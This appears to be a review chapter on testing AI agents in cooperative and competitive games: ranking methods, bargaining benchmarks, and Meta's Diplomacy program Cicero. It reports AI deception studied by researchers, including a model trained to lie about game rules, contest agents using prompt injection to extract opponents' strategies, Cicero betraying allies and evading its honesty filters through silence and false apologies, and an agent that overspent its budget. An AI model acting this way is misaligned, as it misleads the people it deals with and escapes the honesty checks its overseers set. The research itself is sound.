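Testers can attack language models in the same way. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained a small model against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The two models played a game in which hands of rock, paper or scissors determined who valued the coins more. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to profit at the larger one's expense, sometimes by falsely saying that scissors beat rock. When the researchers trained a new exploiter against their own reciprocating agent, the exploiter learned to cooperate instead. These results, like those from Welfare Diplomacy, are estimates of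 how exploitable an agent is, because a different exploiter might have gained more.

### Elo ratings

Welfare and exploitability describe one agent at a time, but competitions need a ranking. Many, including the Concordia Contest, use Elo. If the ratings of A and B are r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

After each game, the system adds K × (S − P) to agent A's rating, where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is A's predicted probability of winning, and K is usually 16 or 32. An unexpected win therefore raises a rating more than an expected one.

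Small differences in rating mean little. Before the Concordia final, MegaMind was rated 1,588 and the eventual winner 1,564, so MegaMind would be expected to win about 53% of their meetings. With K at 32, one loss to that rival would lower MegaMind's rating by 17 points and raise the rival's by the same amount, enough to reverse their order.

Even a huge number of comparisons may not settle which agent ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers and a method closely related to Elo turns the votes into a ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which chatbot ranked first. The researchers searched for the most influential votes to remove, so removing the same number at random would rarely affect the ranking as much.

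Elo gives each player a single number, so even with more data it can't describe a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examines a cycle that an earlier study had observed among the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, called V and P here.

| Match | Actual wins for the first program | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
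| V against P | 70% | 41% |
| P against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against V | 60% | 42% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs.

Copies of an agent can distort the ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the tournament contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. This matters in agent tournaments, where many entries may be small variations on the same program.

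### Voting rules as a check

Lanctot and colleagues treat each game or task as a voter that ranks the agents, and then apply voting rules to the ballots. Three of these rules give different results for the Go programs:

- Copeland's method gives an agent a point for each rival it beats more often than not. Each program beats one other, so all three tie.
- Ranked pairs accepts the most lopsided result first and skips any result that would complete a cycle. It accepts P over Zen, then V over P, and skips Zen over V. The ranking is V, P, Zen.
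- Maximal lotteries give each agent a probability, chosen so that no other agent or mixture of agents would beat the mixture on average. V gets 62.5%, Zen 25% and P 12.5%.

A tie or a split lottery shows the tester a cycle that Elo ratings would not show. Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries also keep their results unaffected when copies of an agent are added, which Copeland's method doesn't guarantee. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this protection to ratings for games with many players and mixed motives.

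Voting rules can be more or less accurate than Elo, depending on the rule. Lanctot and colleagues used 31,049 Diplomacy games between people to test how well each method predicted the order of finish in games left out of its calculations. Copeland's method did best and was significantly better than Elo, but the Borda count, which awards points for each place, was significantly worse. In the Concordia Contest, the agent that won the final had ranked fourth by Elo, second by Copeland's method and eighth by ranked pairs. An agent's exact place means little when it varies this much between methods.

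None of these rankings can replace a welfare score. If a tester ranks agents only by which one scored higher in each game, a game that ends with 6 points each and one that ends with 1 point each both count as draws.

### How prizes for rank reward spite

Caspar Oesterheld argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that ranking can also change how people design their agents. Ideally, he writes, organisers would pay entrants in proportion to their points. But that would reward people just for entering, and charging a fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. So most tournaments reward rank, with money or only with attention.

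Suppose a player has 100 points and a rival has 101. The player can give up 1 point to reduce the rival's score by 5. This loses the player a dollar if each point is worth a dollar, but it helps if only first place earns a prize, because the player then leads 99 to 96. The move also lowers their combined score from 201 to 195, so a tournament with only a first-place prize rewards the player for reducing the total.

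If a tournament has only two entrants and awards prizes by rank, it is zero-sum, whatever the game's payoffs. In a larger field, hurting a random opponent helps less, because that opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. The incentive to hurt opponents can return if only two entrants have a real chance of winning and their programs can recognise each other. Oesterheld guesses that such spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where a program has few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much itself, and that it matters more in complex games.

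He doesn't test this on AI agents, but there is some evidence from people. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) found that in online idea contests where entrants rated each other's work, stronger prize incentives improved the average idea but also increased sabotage through zero-star ratings.

Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Everyone in group A plays only against group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. If the player on 100 and the rival on 101 are both in group A, they never meet, so neither can hurt the other. If they are in different groups, they meet but don't compete for the same prize, and giving up points to hurt the rival only lowers the player's own rank. The split removes the reward for merely lowering an opponent's score, but a player still benefits from exploiting an opponent to raise its own.

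Splitting the entrants into two groups gives less information about each program. With 40 entrants, a full round-robin tests each program against 39 others, while the split tests it against only the 20 in the other group. If the opponents are a random sample of possible partners, the uncertainty in each program's average score grows by about 40%. A larger field makes this loss less serious, but it also weakens the incentive for spite that made the split necessary.

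Outsiders could also undo the remedy by ranking the two groups together. If the organisers publish the programs, anyone can run a full round-robin and post a joint ranking. Even if they publish only the scores, a reader can call the group winner with the higher score the real champion. Once entrants expect a joint ranking to bring prestige, they again have an incentive to hurt opponents from the other group.

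If the organisers published only how far each program finished behind the best in its group, a reader might still be able to put both groups' scores on the same scale, because both groups might include a program that always defects. Publishing only ranks would prevent this, but readers then couldn't tell a near tie from a clear win. It would also encourage entrants to gamble, since a close second place would earn them less credit.

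## Testing how agents bargain

A bargainer's payoff is easier to interpret than its rank if the tester knows how much there was to win. Outsiders rarely know this in real negotiations, because the parties don't reveal the worst terms they would accept. In a test, researchers assign these limits, so they can calculate the best possible deal in advance and measure how far the agents fell short of it.

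### Building the test

To set up a test, researchers assign each agent a private value for every possible outcome. They also choose a disagreement point, a limit on the number of rounds, and a rule for converting the final agreement into a score for each side.

Suppose A and B negotiate over two issues, X and Y, and can divide each in any proportion. A values the whole of X at 8 and the whole of Y at 2, while B values X at 3 and Y at 7. Without a deal, each gets 3. Neither knows the other's values.

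Splitting both issues evenly gives A 4 + 1 = 5 and B 1.5 + 3.5 = 5. Both do better than with no deal, and the result looks fair. But if A takes all of X and B takes all of Y, A gets 8 and B gets 7. Compared with the even split, each has given up half of something it hardly wants for half of something it values highly. The Nash product of their gains over no deal shows the difference clearly:

even split: (5 − 3) × (5 − 3) = 4

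trade: (8 − 3) × (7 − 3) = 20

No other division of the two issues has a higher product, so the trade is the Nash bargaining solution. The table adds a third deal, in which A takes X and also insists on half of Y.

| Deal | A gets | B gets | Total gain over no deal | A's share of that gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 5 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
| A takes X, B takes Y | 8 | 7 | 9 | 56% | 20 |
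| A takes X and half of Y | 9 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 92% | 3 |

Moving from the even split to the trade creates value, because both sides gain. If A then insists on half of Y, it claims value, gaining one more point while B loses 3.5. A tester who scored A only by its share of the gains would rank this last deal first and see little difference between the other two, even though the trade gives A 3 points more than the even split. So a bargaining test needs at least two numbers, one for how much the pair gained and one for how they divided the gain.

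When price is the only issue, as in the failed sale between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, agents can create value only by reaching a deal. To find out whether they can discover a trade in which each concedes on one issue to gain on another, a tester has to give them several issues to negotiate.

Nash derived his product rule from four conditions that no other rule meets together. The deal must leave no room for a Pareto improvement. Players in identical positions must gain equally. Changing the units of one player's points must not change the deal. Removing options that the players wouldn't have chosen must not change it either.

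In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same answer by a different method. In his model, two players take turns making offers, and a deal loses value to them with each round of delay. If each round reduces the value by 10% for both players, the player who makes the first offer should get about 53%. A player who loses less by waiting should get more.

Language model agents seem to respond to patience less strongly than Rubinstein's formula predicts. In one condition of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each round of delay reduced the value by 10% for the seller and 60% for the buyer. Buyers still kept 37.4% of the gains on the more expensive version of the product, compared with 52.7% across all conditions. Under the formula, such a buyer would get at most 16%. The comparison is loose, because the formula assumes that players know each other's values, which these agents didn't.

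The round limit also gives one side more power. If A makes the last offer and B will accept anything better than 3, A can ask for X and almost four sevenths of Y. That gives A about 9.1 and leaves B barely above its disagreement point. Testers should therefore have every agent play both roles. They should also include cases where no deal makes sense. If A and B could each get 8 elsewhere, no division would satisfy both, and a test that rewarded agreement would favor agents that accept bad deals.

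### From books and hats to six-party talks

Early negotiating programs exchanged offers in a fixed format, without language. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), by Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook, added conversation. The researchers trained neural networks on 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. Each player knew only their own values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Some of the trained agents feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later.

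Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) tested negotiations among six parties rather than two. They used the scoreable game, a format for teaching people to negotiate. In the standard version, the parties discuss five issues in a construction project, such as whether a tower should have three, four or five storeys. Each party has a private table of points, up to 100 for its ideal deal, and a minimum acceptable score. The first party opens with a proposal and makes the final one after 24 turns. The deal passes if at least five parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum. Of the 720 possible deals, 55 would pass and only 12 would meet all six minimums.

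Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments on more models, with 20 games per model. They reproduced some of the original findings. Agents reached more deals when the researchers lowered the minimum scores or reduced the number of parties. An agent told to be greedy got a higher score, and a saboteur told to target one party lowered that party's score.

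The effect of greed on the group was less consistent. When all six parties were greedy, agents running on Qwen2.5-72B reached a deal in 15% of games, down from 85%. With GPT-4o mini, the rate fell from 55% to 50%, a difference of one game. When only the Environmental League was greedy, both models reached more deals, whereas GPT-4 had reached fewer in the original study.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not confirm that the benchmark allows an objective comparison of models. The table shows the percentage of each model's final deals that passed. The GPT-4 figures come from the original study. The last row shows the results of a simple program in which each party takes the previous proposal and changes issues in random order until the deal meets its own minimum.

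| Player | Standard game | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81 | 65 | 70 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Mistral Small | 80 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 35 | 15 | 55 |
| Simple program | 63 | 79 | 68 | 83 |

Mistral Small nearly matches Qwen2.5-72B in the standard game but never succeeds in game 3, so how the two models compare depends heavily on which game a tester picks. With 20 games per cell, luck can easily move a figure by 10 points, but it can't explain a gap of 80. The program uses no persuasion, yet it beat GPT-4o mini in all four games, so a high pass rate is weak evidence that an agent negotiates well.

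The agents' instructions also affected the results. The original prompts told agents to consider earlier deals, think about what the others want, list possible proposals and plan ahead. Depending on which of these steps the researchers removed, GPT-4o mini's pass rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Two testers using slightly different prompts could therefore measure very different gaps between the models.

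The reproduction also found that the games were less varied than they seemed. All five supplied games are about construction projects, as are all ten new ones that the researchers generated with the original prompt. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, they got games about other subjects, including a military budget and planning a conference.

Some of the problems were in the software. The original study measured how often agents revealed their secret scores. But when a model left out the marks that separate its public answer from its private notes, the program showed the notes to everyone. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that this caused most of the leaks in their own runs. A tester who didn't read the transcripts would have blamed the agents.

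### Fifteen thousand price negotiations

In December 2026 Yale University publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models. The announcement did not name the models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The description matches *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, an April 2026 paper in which Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, tested models from 2025.

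In an ordinary chat, "what about 25?" could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. To avoid this ambiguity, the researchers gave agents one command for making a binding offer and another for sending a message, so a program could read every offer, acceptance and refusal without interpretation. The seller posted a price for an item from Craigslist or Amazon, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to bargain. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items. A deal could benefit both sides for 400 of those items but not for the other 200.

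The table gives the average share of the available gains that each model kept when it reached a deal, and that share multiplied by its deal rate.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Buyer's share × deal rate | Seller's share × deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
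| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Most models did better as sellers, who name the first price. Even o3 kept only 32.3% as a buyer when the seller was a copy of itself. If the models hadn't swapped roles, a tester might have mistaken the seller's advantage for skill.

o3 bargained hard but still had the highest deal rate in both roles, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened high and then came down quickly. Its first ask averaged 3.04 times its cost, compared with about twice the cost for the other models, and in each round it gave up 55% of the profit it was still asking for. At those rates, a seller with a cost of $100 would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share, yet it also had the lowest deal rate (86.4%).

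These results compare five models, and no experiment tested whether o3 would lose its advantage if it opened lower. The prompt also advised every agent to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the results may partly reflect how well each model followed that advice.

On the 200 items without a sensible deal, o3 had a different kind of advantage as a buyer, because some sellers accepted prices below their own cost. GPT-4.1 did so for 23 items against o3 and for none against any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 19 against o3. As a seller, o3 never did. A total of all agreements would count these sales as successes, although the seller would have been better off walking away.

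Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models in the same environment. Training them to imitate another model's negotiations roughly doubled the share of the gains the models kept, but they closed fewer deals. After reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, they closed more deals again but lost some of the increase in their share. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad one.

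### Prompt contests and agent protocols

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT held a competition that varied the agents' instructions instead of the models. Each entrant wrote the prompt for an agent, which then negotiated with every other agent in a round-robin modeled on Axelrod's. MIT Sloan reports that the entrants came from more than 40 countries and that their agents conducted over 180,000 negotiations, from simple sales to contracts with several issues.

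Agents that negotiated warmly got better results, while aggressive ones deadlocked more often. MIT Sloan says the agents followed some classic principles of human negotiation but also used tactics that people don't. One was prompt injection, in which an agent slips instructions into a message to make the other side reveal its strategy.

The link between warmth and success is less certain than the size of the competition suggests. Entrants chose their own tone, and those who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. Each agent also played many times, so there were far fewer independent prompts than negotiations. A cleaner test would change only a prompt's tone and replay the same cases.

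Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies find each other, delegate work and negotiate. It specifies how agents exchange messages but doesn't check whether an offer makes sense. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao added software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. They compared free conversation, a fixed format for offers, and the fixed format with checking, running 30 trials of each with two models.

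The two models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of trials in free conversation, and both reached 100% with a fixed format. The difference is one or two deals out of 30, which could easily be chance. An earlier count showed a much larger gap, but an audit found that the software had misread the outcomes of free conversations. The checking layer also made results vary less from trial to trial, which may be more useful to a company than one extra deal.

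Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction for one item in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder can never do better than by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. A bidder who values the item at 100 and faces a rival bid of 90 pays 90 whether it bids 95 or 100, but if the rival bids 97, a bid of 95 loses an item it could have bought for 97. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so only once, though it usually came close. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so looking only at who won would not have revealed this difference.

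In a third task, three parties had to divide goods fairly, but only 4.2% of attempts produced usable results. Albayaydh and Zhao report this task as a failure, so their positive findings cover only two-party bargaining and simple auctions.

### A market for real belongings

In Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran for 69 of its employees, the values came from the participants themselves. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and haggled in the company's chat software. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, which one agent bought because its owner had told it to buy itself a gift.

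The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged real goods based on the deals in one of the all-Opus versions, but they learned which one only after filling in a survey.

Because the models were assigned at random, this is better evidence about the effect of a stronger agent than a comparison of models from different companies. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is substantial given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike, with the same owner and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the price effect may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding promising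 trades.

Opus also completed about two more deals per person. An additional deal can leave both colleagues better off, whereas the price difference only moved money from one to the other. But some of those deals may have replaced ones other agents would have made, and Anthropic's figures don't show how much the market as a whole gained.

Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that it favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly. Participants answered after seeing the results of all four markets, so they could compare them.

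The rankings are less conclusive. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them, and 11 preferred Haiku's results. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference for the stronger agent. The survey results do show that an owner's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well an agent bargained, since the ratings hardly differed despite clear differences in price.

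Some participants told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave these instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies on tone. In the Yale experiments, o3's success was associated with high opening prices, which an agent can state politely. The MIT competition looked at how agents spoke. An agent that speaks warmly and opens with an ambitious offer might do well in both, but neither study varied the two separately. Project Deal's participants were also colleagues trading small items, and some said they didn't want to come across as hagglers.

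A more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how accurately the agents represented their owners' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and ranked ten books themselves. Between any two of these books, the agent preferred the same one as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trading went well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. A negotiation test with assigned values leaves this problem out, so an agent could get a perfect score on one and still choose the wrong book for its owner.

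Anthropic then replayed each of these markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model mattered more than the instructions.

### When a stronger model gets less

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes another study in which stronger agents had the advantage. Weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equals. It also mentions a buyer's agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when it was supposed to spend $500. Exceeding a budget is a more basic problem than weak bargaining, which is why the Yale researchers counted violations of an agent's own limit separately from its share of the gains.

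*PieArena* (2026) used negotiation cases from business schools to compare language model agents with people. It covers 167 sessions between people at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations involving agents. It reports that the leading agents performed at the level of MBA students.

*LLM Rationalis?*, however, compared four models with people and found that better models were no better at negotiating. People adapted to the situation and worked out what the other side wanted. The models tended to anchor at one extreme of the possible range and aim for a fixed point, even when the balance of power changed. A model with this habit can do well in a standard sale and still fail when its position is unusually weak or strong, so testers should vary the disagreement point as well as the opponent.

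The supply-chain study mentioned earlier is the clearest exception. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 left the seller with gains of $2,823, while the older and smaller GPT-4o mini left the seller with $1,699. GPT-4o mini bargained aggressively and closed deals less reliably, but it kept more for its owner when it succeeded. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that a company shouldn't assume a more capable model will get it the lowest price.

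GPT-5.2 may have been unable to get a lower price, or it may have tended to seek even deals. A tester could find out by running the same sale with an explicit instruction to maximize the buyer's profit and seeing whether the price falls. If it does, the model was already able to bargain for a lower price, and its owner would have to decide whether to tell it to.

Benchmarks that score only one side reward such an instruction. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run an online business and bargain with suppliers, every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the sessions it completed with honest suppliers. With so few failures, the ranking depends almost entirely on how much of the price range the buyer keeps. The agents that kept the most per deal occasionally held out until the talks collapsed. A model can therefore rank higher by taking more from its suppliers without creating more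 value.

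## Diplomacy: what winning a negotiation game shows

A bargaining benchmark measures little besides the deal, but Diplomacy also requires players to move armies and fleets well, so a program can win through good negotiation or good tactics. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, was the first program to match strong human players at the full game, with free conversation. Other researchers have since examined how much its conversations contributed to its wins and whether its messages were honest.

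### How Cicero tied its words to its moves

Cicero combined a planner, which chose moves, with a small language model, which wrote messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that "intents" linked the two, each one a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is messaging. If the intent has Cicero entering Bulgaria with Italy's help, the language model writes a message asking Italy for that help.

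The researchers trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games between people, and each message needed an intent. Players lie and change their minds, so the moves they went on to make weren't a reliable guide to what they intended when they wrote a message. The researchers instead trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed to be telling the truth, and used its predictions as the intents. On a small test set, these intents matched the content of the message 97% of the time.

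During a game, Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message:

1. A model that imitated human players predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversation.
2. The planner adjusted these predictions, on the assumption that players also look for moves that pay.
3. Cicero chose the best move for itself against the adjusted predictions. From the moves its partner was likely to make, it chose the one that would help Cicero most.
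4. The language model wrote several candidate messages that fitted both sets of moves.
5. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

When the negotiation time ran out, Cicero played the last move it had chosen.

The adjustment in step 2 determines how far Cicero believed what people told it. The planner gives each possible move a probability proportional to

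τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the imitation model's probability for move a, u(a) is what the move is worth to the player, and λ sets how much weight habit gets. Suppose that, after a friendly conversation, the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of keeping a truce and a 20% chance of attacking, and that attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40%. With λ at 0.01, it rises to almost 100%.

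Cicero could respond to a promise without relying on it. In one example, Cicero played France and offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero withdrew its fleet and moved its armies away from the coast. When England demanded that Cicero also vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left its armies in place to defend.

Cicero chose its own move by maximizing u(a) + λ log τ(a), where u(a) is the move's expected value, τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person in Cicero's seat would make that move given the conversation, and λ was only 0.003. If the conversation made such a person four times as likely to keep a truce as to attack, Cicero would still attack if doing so was worth just 0.005 more. What Cicero had already said therefore only weakly constrained its plan, even though its messages followed that plan closely.

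From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation turns. Its 82 opponents didn't know that a program was playing. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

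### Whether the talking helped

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's negotiating from its tactics. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero controlled all seven powers, with three able to communicate and four playing in silence. The three communicated normally in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about moves got through. In the remaining 60, the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

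In the best of these conditions, where only messages about moves got through, a power gained 0.2 more supply centres than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres, 14 times as much. An agent assigned a strong power can therefore look more skilled than it is, as can one assigned the seller's role in the price negotiations.

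This experiment doesn't show how Cicero would have done with people if it couldn't talk. Copies of Cicero choose moves in the same way and may need few words to coordinate, while a person might not help a silent player. But in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, also attributes Cicero's success to its knowledge of which moves to make and says that it "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying".

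The researchers then ran 24 games with people. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that they were facing a program, and Cicero took the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had had the same chance. Comparing results for each of the seven powers is more informative. Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did with every power, but the gap ranged from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

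To measure the negotiation itself, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of messages, and they logged Cicero's intents. A program then translated the messages into moves and looked for broken commitments and persuasion. A player broke a commitment by announcing a move and then not ordering it. A player was persuaded if they ordered a move that another player had suggested and that wasn't in their original plan.

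| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade others in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded twice as often as Cicero's. Cicero's arguments may have been weaker, or players may have been reluctant to follow a bot's advice. Players had become fairly good at recognizing Cicero by the end of a game.

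The counts of broken commitments are less reliable. When the researchers checked about 4,800 messages, only about half of those the detector flagged contained a broken commitment (a precision of 0.51), and it missed 29% of the messages that did contain one (a recall of 0.71). The detector flagged 53 of Cicero's messages to people. At these error rates, about 27 of the 53 contained broken commitments, and the true total was about 38. If the error rates were the same for people and Cicero, people still broke their word more often per message. But the rates may have differed, since people and Cicero write differently.

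The comparison also depends on the denominator, because Cicero sent about twice as many messages per seat as people did. The detector flagged about as many broken commitments per seat per game for Cicero (1.3) as for people (1.4).

The players, however, marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But their suspicions were unreliable. People marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the receivers made 162 accusations but identified only five of those lies.

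People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each count by the number of messages people sent to that type of recipient gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still substantial gap.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta's researchers presented Cicero as winning without much lying. In their paper, they called it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta credited its strength partly to "its use of honesty". Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. He also said it learned not to volunteer information. Noam Brown, another member, was more guarded. He said in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that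 the team had filtered out the most extreme deception, but that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the published transcripts and disagreed in *AI Deception*. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea. It then promised England support there, and once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. Cicero also told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend when its servers had actually been down for ten minutes.

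Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had written that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally but sometimes changed its mind. That could have happened even in the North Sea case, because Cicero recalculated its plan after every message. It could have planned to attack England, then to support it, and then to attack it again. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that this reading is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, since England is misled either way. Park and colleagues avoid the question of intention by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. Comparing each message with the intent behind it could settle the question, and Wongkamjan and colleagues' logs would allow this for their own games.

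Meta's claim is strongest for moves in the current turn, because Cicero wrote its messages to match the move it planned to play at the time. For later turns, the intended moves came from the model that imitated people, not from the planner. An offer of a lasting alliance therefore reflected what human players tend to do in such a position, and Cicero had no plan behind it. A filter that compares messages with planned moves also couldn't check statements about the past, or about a girlfriend, because they don't correspond to any move.

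In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero and co-wrote Meta's paper, describes another way Cicero got around its honesty rules. When Cicero was about to do something a player would dislike, every honest message about its plan would have hurt it strategically, so the filters rejected them all and Cicero went silent. On the next turn, it would often apologize for not seeing the player's message in time and say that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted the excuse, at least the first time. Zijlstra suspects that Cicero learned it from people in the training games, who say such things after a silence.

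His account is one developer's recollection and includes no counts, but he was on the team and had little reason to make Cicero look worse. It also explains how Cicero could have a low rate of broken commitments and still deceive players regularly. When Cicero stayed silent and later gave a false apology, it had announced no move for a detector to check.

Players can even mislead without words. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy without messages. He played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. It first moved into one of his home centres, then repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need it. He took this as an offer to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, and it attacked at once.

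Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero deceived people, by their definition, but the researchers selected those examples from the transcripts, so the examples can't show how often it happened. Wongkamjan and colleagues' counts suggest that Cicero broke its word about specific moves no more often than people did. These findings can both be true, and "largely honest" is fair only in comparison with human Diplomacy players and only for the moves that Cicero announced.

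### General-purpose models at the same board

Meta built Cicero specifically to play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harness, software that lets an ordinary language model play the game without special training. The harness describes the board in text and lists every legal move and the nearest enemies and unclaimed centres for each unit. Even a model with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer, can use it to finish a full game.

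In their benchmark, the tested model always plays France and copies of the same small model, Devstral-Small, always play the other six powers, because differences in country and opponents most easily distort a comparison. Each tested model plays 20 games, which end by 1925 at the latest and have three rounds of negotiation per phase. The score is the number of years survived plus the number of centres and, for a winner, the years remaining before the 1925 limit. If France survives to the end with 12 centres, it scores 25 + 12 = 37.

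OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 (±3.1), and Llama 3.3 70B came sixth with 38.1 (±2.5), so the order of the top six is uncertain. Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4, about what a model would score by surviving as France with four or five centres. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. The score doesn't measure how well a model negotiates. The models also played only France, so the ranking might differ for a power with a weaker position.

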